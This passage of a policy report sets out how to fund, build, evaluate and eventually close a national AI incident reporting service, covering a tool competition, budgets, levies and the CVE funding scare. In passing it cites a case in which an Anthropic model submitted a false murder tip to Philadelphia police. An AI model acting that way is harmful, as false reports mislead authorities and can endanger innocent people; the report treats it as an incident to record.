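| Genuine reports flagged as forged | At most 2%, and at most 3% for second-language writers | Flagging everything doubtful |
| Analyst time per finished record, in stage 3 | At least 30% less than without the tool | Winning the test with a tool that slows people down |

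The measures come in pairs because a useless tool can score well on any one of them. Rehse and colleagues make the same point about AI models, noting that the safest model is one that generates nothing. Even a tool that meets these pass marks leaves considerable uncertainty. If it misses four of 200 severe reports, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so people would still have to check the reports it ranks low.

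The ranking of the tools that pass should reflect how much time their mistakes waste. In a hypothetical contest, tool A links 95% of the duplicates but wrongly files 4% of the new faults under old ones, while tool B links only 80% of the duplicates but misfiles 0.5% of the new faults. A missed duplicate wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time, but a misfiled new fault takes five hours to fix because somebody has to untangle the records after more people have complained.

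| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed duplicates | 75 | 300 |
| New faults filed under old ones | 80 | 10 |
| Reports handled correctly | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Analyst time lost | 412 hours | 100 hours |

Tool A is more accurate but wastes four times as much time. Tool B is the better choice as long as a misfiled fault wastes more than about 32 minutes, so the host doesn't need a precise estimate to choose between them. The host needs to publish its time estimates before the competition starts, or the losing teams will suspect that it picked the winner first and set the estimates to match.

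**Repeated testing.** Teams can also game a good measure by trying repeatedly. On Chatbot Arena, the public compares models without knowing which is which. Rehse and colleagues consider it difficult to game, but in 2025 Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. If random variation typically shifts a score by two points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about four points too high. In this competition, each team would get two trial runs per stage and one final run on reports that no tool had processed before.

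**Data access.** Teams should never receive the hidden reports, and should submit their software for the organisers to run on computers with no internet connection. For the Netflix Prize, Netflix released film ratings without customers' names, but researchers identified some customers by comparing the data with public reviews. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a lawsuit and questions from the FTC. Incident reports are far more sensitive than film ratings. Running entries offline also rules out commercial models that run on their developers' computers. This is an advantage, because otherwise the organisers might have to send complaints about a company's model to that same company.

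**Ownership.** The economic case for letting winners keep their intellectual property is that entrants otherwise neglect whatever the rules don't measure, such as ease of use, because they can't profit from it later. Challenge Works cites a 2018 model by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag to this effect. That incentive is weaker when the only customers are a few public agencies, so the competition should instead require all teams, including those eliminated, to publish their code under an open-source licence at the end of each stage. The host could then use the simplest prototype if it proves the most practical, even if its team was eliminated. Teams could still sell installation and support, which gives them a reason to make the tool easy to run. The host should keep its forgery settings secret so that attackers can't practise against them.

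Before the competition opens, a named host should sign a commitment to pay £250,000 a year for two years to support a tool that meets the pass marks. The host's analysts should help write the test and judge the finalists, because they will be the ones using the tool. In stage 3, the funder holds back £200,000 from each team until the analysts have used its tool for three months without the team's help. If no host will sign, the funder should stop after stage 1, because the later stages would probably produce another set of ideas that nobody acts on.

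All £3 million goes to the teams. Having two people each spend 15 minutes labelling every one of the 10,000 hidden reports, at £40 an hour, adds £200,000. Staff, attackers and secure computers might cost another £400,000, and the promise to buy adds £500,000. A funder that announces a £3 million competition therefore needs about £4.1 million. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* is a precedent for paying for test data separately. It offers up to £4.5 million for projects that create datasets and benchmarks for AI.

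### Company money and short grants

AI companies could easily afford to fund the whole competition, and they already help fund two of the existing programmes. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. One of the project's seven listed advisers works at Google DeepMind, and another joined OpenAI's board in 2024. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the AI Safety Fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over.

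There is no evidence that any company has steered these grants in its own favour, and most of the research would not embarrass a particular company. But an incident tool may show that one funder's model causes more harm than another's. A company could also damage the project by withdrawing its funding. If it had promised a fifth of the £3 million and withdrew before stage 3, the finalists would be £600,000 short just as the tool began to process real complaints.

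Companies should therefore pay their whole contribution to a public body before the competition opens. They should have no say in the choice of winners, the pass marks or what the teams publish. They can still offer technical advice, which the organisers will need, as long as every team receives it.

The competition lasts two years, and the promise to buy adds another two. Four years is longer than most of the grants described here, but a reporting service has to run for decades, so its permanent running costs need a different source of money. The funder should also set aside a small sum to check whether analysts are still using the tool 18 months after the last competition payment. If they have gone back to their spreadsheets, the check should find out why and report the reasons to the next funder.

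## Pay for the service year after year and decide whether to continue

In January 2026 the AI Incident Database asked companies and the public for money. It had run on a tight budget for eight years, but in December its traffic exceeded its free server capacity. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that in November alone users, possibly including AI agents, had transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

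Donations pay for adding and labelling incidents, hosting, maintaining the software, improving the methods and starting new projects. Hosting caused the sudden increase, but the editors would be harder to replace. The AI Incident Database's contributors page lists only two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, eight times as many as the next named person. Much of the engineering comes from the Digital Safety Research Institute, which became a partner in 2024 and is part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The AIAAIC repository is similarly highly dependent on two individuals, according to *AI Incident Monitoring*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong.

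Outsiders can't tell what the AI Incident Database costs. According to Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative*, the nonprofit behind the database reports all its expenses through another organisation, so its own tax filing shows an income of $1.

McGregor doubts that philanthropy suits maintenance, although donors have paid for it before. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $100,000 for maintaining the database. That might pay one editor for a year, after which someone would have to apply again. McGregor thinks the most reliable long-term income would come from the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose firms help businesses follow rules and avoid losses. The appeal offered a limited number of these firms a one-year trial sponsorship. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to the data, a chance to use the database's brand, and direct input into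 its development.

By August the database had at least one such sponsor, Trustible, which sells software for managing a company's use of AI. According to *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), Trustible's software writes a short statement of what the AI in each incident was meant to do, then compares it with the AI uses a client has listed. For example, a client that uses AI to suggest code would see an incident in which another company's coding tool reproduced unlicensed code.

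This is a sensible use of the database, and it shows what sponsors will pay for. A compliance firm's clients care more about hiring tools and coding assistants than about a chatbot that talks pensioners out of their savings. Nothing suggests that Trustible has influenced what the editors include, and the database refuses paid blog posts. Still, it is odd for a database that is supposed to be neutral to sell direct input into its development.

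The appeal has not visibly solved the problem. McGregor had promised a series of posts on funding, but the AI Incident Database's blog had published no second part by mid-August, and the August post still asked readers to donate. The editors were still working in September, when incident numbers on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* had reached 1697. The sponsorship trial should end in early 2027, and the sponsors' decisions on renewal will be much better evidence than their initial sign-ups.

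### An illustrative budget

A national host would cost far more than a volunteer database, mainly because it would investigate reports as well as record them. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose 100,000 reports arrive each year and automatic filters leave 30,000 for people to read. If an analyst spends 20 minutes sorting each one, sorting takes 10,000 hours in total. One in twenty then needs 20 hours of analysis, which adds 30,000 hours. If an analyst has 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, the host needs 25 analysts. At $200,000 each for salary, benefits and office costs, they cost $5 million a year.

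Without the filters, the host would need 133,000 hours of work, about 83 analysts and $17 million under the same assumptions. This overstates how much the filters save, because it assumes that one in twenty pieces of spam would also get 20 hours of analysis. If only the original 1,500 reports got that much analysis, the host would need about 40 analysts and $8 million.

The number of serious cases affects the budget more than the amount of spam does. If 10% of the reports left after filtering needed full analysis instead of 5%, the analysts would cost $8.75 million. At 2%, they would cost $2.75 million. Nobody knows what the percentage would be for AI, so a funder should pay for a three-month pilot before setting the budget.

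| Item | Yearly cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and analysis | $5.0 million | 25 analysts |
| Checks on the filters | $0.15 million | Reading 5% of the 70,000 reports set aside |
| Software | $1.5 million | 4 engineers, hosting, language models and security tests |
| Legal work | $0.6 million | 3 lawyers to protect confidential reports and answer court demands |
| Outreach | $0.8 million | 2 staff, translation, advertising and replies to reporters |
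| Management and evaluation | $0.95 million | 4 staff and an outside review |
| **Total** | **$9.0 million** | About 39 people |

This comes to $90 for each report received. NASA's aviation system provides a rough check. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine put that system's budget at about $2 million for 30,000 reports a year, or $67 each, which is perhaps $130 in today's money. The FDA spent only about $6 per report on its seven databases, but that covered running the databases, not paying the experts who investigate the reports.

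The total is slightly below the $10 million to $25 million a year that Croxton and colleagues expected a US hub to cost. Robusto gives no estimate for the later version of the proposal. Both suggest NIST as the host, and either hub would be a large commitment for the agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Recommendations* described NIST as chronically underfunded and urged Congress to grant its full request of $47.7 million for AI work in fiscal year 2025. A $9 million hub would have taken almost a fifth of that request.

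The budget also has to change with the number of reports. About $3.85 million of the total is roughly fixed, and each additional 10,000 reports adds about $515,000. A host that receives 10,000 reports in its first year would cost about $4.4 million, and one that receives 500,000 would cost nearly $30 million. Better software could lower the cost per report. Russo and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database still relies on experts to match each new report to an incident by hand, which limits how far it can grow.

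### Who should pay

A host can get its core funding, the money that keeps the service running, from six main sources.

| Source | Stability | Independence | Who ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual government budget | Good while legislators care, but they can cut it every year | No company money, but open to lobbying | Taxpayers |
| Levy on developers | Good once a law sets it, though companies may sue | Good if the government collects it | Developers and, in part, their customers |
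| User fees | Good only if companies need something from the host | Companies bargain over what the fees buy | Companies that use the service, and their customers |
| Pooled industry fund | Weak, because members can leave | Better than direct payments from one company | The developers that volunteer |
| Sponsorship | Usually a year at a time | Sponsors expect something in return | The sponsors' clients |
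| Philanthropy | Usually one to three years | Depends on where the donor's wealth comes from | Donors |

**Annual budgets.** NASA's aviation reporting system has run on government money for 50 years, mostly from the FAA, so a regulator can pay for a system without running it. An AI system may be politically harder to fund. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that governments find it fairly easy to collect data on security flaws because almost everyone sees the benefit. Records of harm are more contentious because they can increase the legal liability of powerful companies. Those companies could quietly oppose the host's budget every year at little cost.

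**User fees.** Drug makers pay the FDA to review their products, and in fiscal year 2026 the fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.7 million. They pay because they can't sell a drug without FDA approval. AI developers need no such approval in the United States, so a reporting host would have nothing comparable to charge for.

The FDA's experience also shows how payers can shape a service. Congress created the fees in 1992 to speed up reviews, and for the first ten years the agency could not spend them on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress relaxed this rule in 2002 and again in 2007. The FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their analysis.

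**A levy** would suit AI better because developers would have to pay it whether or not they wanted anything from the host. The EU already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the Commission had set out the method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. Meta had also complained that a platform with many users pays nothing if it makes a loss. Several AI developers have lost billions while serving hundreds of millions of people, so an AI levy should depend on revenue or spending instead of profit.

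The levy should never depend on how many reports a company files, because that would penalise companies for being candid. The rate could be tiny. If the developers covered by the levy spent $300 billion a year on computing equipment and buildings, raising $9 million would take $30 for every $1 million they spent. Customers would not notice even if developers passed on all of it. A minimum size would exempt small companies, but it would also exempt some developers whose open models create a lot of work for the host.

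**Pooled funds** are the voluntary version. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. The money would pay for independent tests of models, not for incident reports, but the design is useful for both. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that none depended on the company it was judging. As an example of such dependence, they cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it.

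Even at the bottom of that range, a single company's contribution would cover the illustrative budget. But a company can stop paying, and is most likely to do so after the host publishes something embarrassing, which is when the host most needs the money. A binding five-year commitment would help, but a company that objects to a levy will probably object to that too.

Philanthropy avoids this problem only if the donor's money comes from somewhere else. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Stan, the next and much larger wave of such donations depends on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, and Fortune reported that its shares fell below the offer price within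 a week and then rose about 45% above it. A host that relied on this money would struggle to plan its payroll and would have a financial interest in the success of companies whose failures it records.

The best arrangement is probably a levy set by law, collected by the government and paid to the host under a budget fixed for several years. A smaller public appropriation should cover the fixed costs, so that the service survives if a court suspends the levy. Until such a law passes, the realistic choice in most countries is an ordinary government budget. Philanthropy is a good way to fund the pilot and outside evaluations, since both have an end date.

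### The day the CVE list almost stopped

Relying on one funder is risky even when the funder values the service. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw an identification number, and security tools around the world depend on it. In April 2025 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the list, disclosed that the US government had not renewed its contract, which was about to expire. The website would stay up, but MITRE would stop adding flaws to the list after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

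CISA, the only sponsor, extended the contract at the last minute. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reports that the extension was for 11 months and the whole agreement was worth $57.8 million. If that sum covers both the original year and the extension, the programme and the related work in the contract cost about $30 million a year.

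MITRE and CISA explained the scare differently. A MITRE vice-president thanked CISA because it had "identified incremental funding to keep the programs operational". Hartman, speaking for CISA in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, denied that there had been a funding issue and blamed "a contract administration issue". CISA's explanation is hardly more comforting for a host, since an AI reporting service could have a willing funder and enough money and still come within a day of stopping because of unfinished paperwork.

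The contract is safer now. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated it, and that the programme seems to have moved from being funded with leftover money to a protected part of CISA's budget. But the terms are secret even from members of the programme's advisory board, one of whom has asked for them repeatedly. In September CISA published a plan to improve data quality. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to judge any improvement.

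Users arranged backups before they knew whether the repair would last. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own system for identifying flaws, and a private company reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), written for governments in South-East Asia, treats the scare as a warning about worldwide dependence on one registry. Backups are sensible, but two numbering systems can assign different numbers to the same flaw. An AI host would have the same problem if a funding scare led every country to create its own dictionary of models and tools.

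Congress may write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that supporters planned to attach the change to the annual defence bill. Officials answered that a formal basis could help but that rigid rules might stop the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The law for an AI host could meet both concerns by fixing the host's existence, minimum budget and confidentiality promises, while letting the host decide the reporting form, the software and most of the categories.

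Four cheap precautions would also have made the CVE scare much less frightening:

- the funder must give a year's notice before it ends the contract;
- the host keeps enough in reserve to run for that year, about $9 million in the illustrative budget;
- a second institution holds an encrypted copy of the reports and can take over;
- the contract and the measures of success are public.

Many government agencies can't legally hold a reserve of that size. In that case the legislature should approve the money two years in advance.

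### How to tell whether the service earns its money

The number of reports is the easiest figure to publish, but it also rises with publicity and trust in the host. The following four measures are more useful if the host defines them before the service opens.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to warning | Days, with separate figures for the time before and after the report arrived | A host can be fast by issuing warnings that turn out to be wrong |
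| Share that lead to a fix | Faults with a confirmed fix within 90 days, divided by all faults the host referred to somebody who could act | The host may refer only easy cases |
| Repeat incidents | Occurrences of a fault after the fix or warning, per million hours of use | Better monitoring finds more repeats |
| Returning reporters | Organisations that reported last year and again this year, divided by all that reported last year | A company with no new incidents looks as if it has lost trust |

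The false murder tip in Philadelphia shows why the first measure needs two parts, the time before the host receives a report and the time the host then takes to warn other developers. Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days after its model submitted it. If a host had received the report on the same day as the police and warned other developers a week later, the total would have been 88 days, but the host could have shortened only the last seven. The host should publish both the median and the slowest tenth of cases, because the median can look good even when a few delays are dangerous.

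The second measure should count faults rather than reports. NASA sends out about one alert for every 280 reports, so measuring the share of reports that lead to an alert would score one of the world's most admired reporting systems at 0.4%. Most reports add detail to a known problem or describe something minor, but the host needs them to find the exceptions.

Repeat incidents have to be measured relative to use. Suppose agents repeated a known fault 12 times in 40 million hours of use before the host's warning and 15 times in 120 million hours afterwards. The count would have risen by 25%, but the rate would have fallen by 58%, from 0.30 to 0.125 per million hours.

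Repeat reporting is the best early sign of trust, because the other measures can take years to settle. NASA can't track whether individuals report again, because it destroys their names. The host of an AI reporting system could track companies through the sealed codes that replace their names, and could ask members of the public whether they have reported before. It should also ask whether they heard what happened to their earlier report, because people who never get an answer have little reason to file another.

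A funder may also want to know how much harm the service must prevent to justify its cost of $9 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values one prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, the service would justify its cost if it prevented about two deaths every three years. If it prevented only financial losses, it would have to prevent 7,500 losses a year, at $1,200 each. The funder would still need evidence of how much harm the service actually prevents.

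### Did older reporting systems reduce harm?

Individual warnings provide the clearest evidence of a reporting system's value. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 VAERS, the vaccine database, had received 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded into itself and become blocked. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine that month, and the maker withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one case in 10,000 infants. Without the warning, the vaccine might have caused about 100 more cases for every further million infants vaccinated.

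The warning also left American infants without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006. In poor countries, where the disease killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, the delay may have done more harm than the vaccine would have. An evaluation should therefore count what people lose when a product disappears. The same applies to an AI tool that gives some patients bad advice but is the only source of advice many of them have.

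RotaShield was withdrawn unusually quickly. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. Reports of individual cases were part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. But the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades.

**Aviation** reporting has the better reputation, but the evidence that it works is in some ways weaker. Although fatal accidents became much rarer after NASA's system opened in 1976, simulators, engines and collision warnings also improved, so the trend is weak evidence of the system's contribution. The crash of TWA Flight 514, which helped to create the reporting system, also led the FAA to require equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Nobody can separate the effect of that equipment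 from the effect of the reporting system using the accident rate alone.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley tested this learning more directly with data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not become safer after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This supports collecting a short list of alarming near misses more than collecting every one, and suggests the host has to explain why a harmless-looking event was dangerous.

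The most discouraging evidence comes from hospitals. In 2015, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies of hospital incident reporting. They found that the systems could improve local procedures, but there was little evidence that they improved patients' health or changed the culture. A 2012 US government inspection found that hospital systems captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients, and that the reported events led to few changes in policy or practice.

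Critics of these systems argue that many collect far more than they use. Carl Macrae, who has since studied AI incidents with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2016 that healthcare had copied aviation in collecting reports but had paid too little attention to investigating them and making changes. Staff then see no result from their reports and stop filing them. This criticism is persuasive, so if the host has to save $2 million, it should accept fewer kinds of report before it cuts the time for analysis.

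Most of the studies of hospital reporting could not have detected a moderate benefit, because a good system makes more harm visible and so can make a hospital look worse. They therefore don't show that reporting has no effect. The strongest statistical evidence comes from data breach laws, which changed at different times in different US states. This allowed Kesari's study to compare states before and after the change. Identity theft complaints fell, but this may be because companies became more careful, not because anyone learned from the reports.

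An AI host could produce better evidence than most of its predecessors if it plans the comparison before it opens. It should not withhold an urgent warning from anyone, but it can test ways of delivering less urgent ones. Suppose 400 companies use a tool with a moderate fault. The host sends them all the same bulletin, then phones 200 of them at random. After six months, 60% of those it phoned have fixed the fault, and 45% of the others have. The calls raised the share by 15 percentage points, with a likely range of about 5 to 25. The host can then decide whether that gain is worth the staff time.

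This kind of experiment shows whether a warning leads to a fix. To learn whether the whole service reduces harm, governments could make reporting mandatory in one industry or region at a time and compare incident rates before and after the change. Those rates have to come from company logs sampled by outsiders, because the number of reports will rise wherever reporting becomes mandatory, even if incidents do not.

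### Decide in advance when to expand, change or close it

A programme that is hard to evaluate is also hard to close, because its staff can point to a good warning every year even when critics can point to thousands of unread reports. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that legislators require periodic reviews or include a sunset clause, which makes the rules lapse on a set date unless somebody renews them.

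Sunset clauses need care because a legislature can let a useful law lapse by accident. The American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired at the end of September 2025 and returned in November only through a temporary extension. An expiry date is reasonable for the list of events that companies must report, but it should never apply to the confidentiality of reports already filed.

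The first full review should happen after three years, with a shorter check on the near-miss list after two. The reviewers should not work for the host, the developers or the department that pays for the service. They should read a random sample of cases as well as the published measures, and ask developers which warnings contained information that was new to them. The thresholds in the next table are suggestions, and a host should adjust them after its pilot.

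| What the reviewers find | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The host sends most warnings within ten working days of the first report, companies fix at least 60% of the faults referred to them, and serious events keep occurring outside the scope | Add one new category of event, with money to analyse it |
| The backlog exceeds 30 days' work for two quarters in a row | Hire analysts or narrow the scope, and add no categories |
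| Many reports arrive, but few warnings contain anything new | Rewrite the form and the list of events, then review again after a year |
| Few reports arrive, but logs or public posts show many incidents | Change the legal protection, the duty to report or the host |
| Few reports arrive, and independent checks also find few incidents | Keep a small core service that can grow quickly |
| Two reviews in a row find almost no useful warnings, or another body does the same work better | Close the service |

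The fourth and fifth findings look the same in the host's own statistics but require opposite decisions. The reviewers need the log samples or an outside search of public posts to tell them apart, which is one reason to pay for active surveillance even when money is short.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, where the politics are easier and the methods are well established, and broaden the scope once they have the staff. This is a good way to get a programme funded, but it would leave out the man who doubled his blood thinner and the women rejected by the hiring tool, and officials may find it convenient never to broaden the scope. The law should set a date by which the host must either add safety incidents or publish its reasons for not doing so.

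If the service closes, the host should stop accepting new reports on an announced date and spend its last year finishing or handing over open cases. The web address should direct people to whoever takes over. The identification numbers should keep working, because other databases will refer to them. The host should either transfer the reports to an institution legally bound by the original confidentiality promises or destroy the names before transferring anything.
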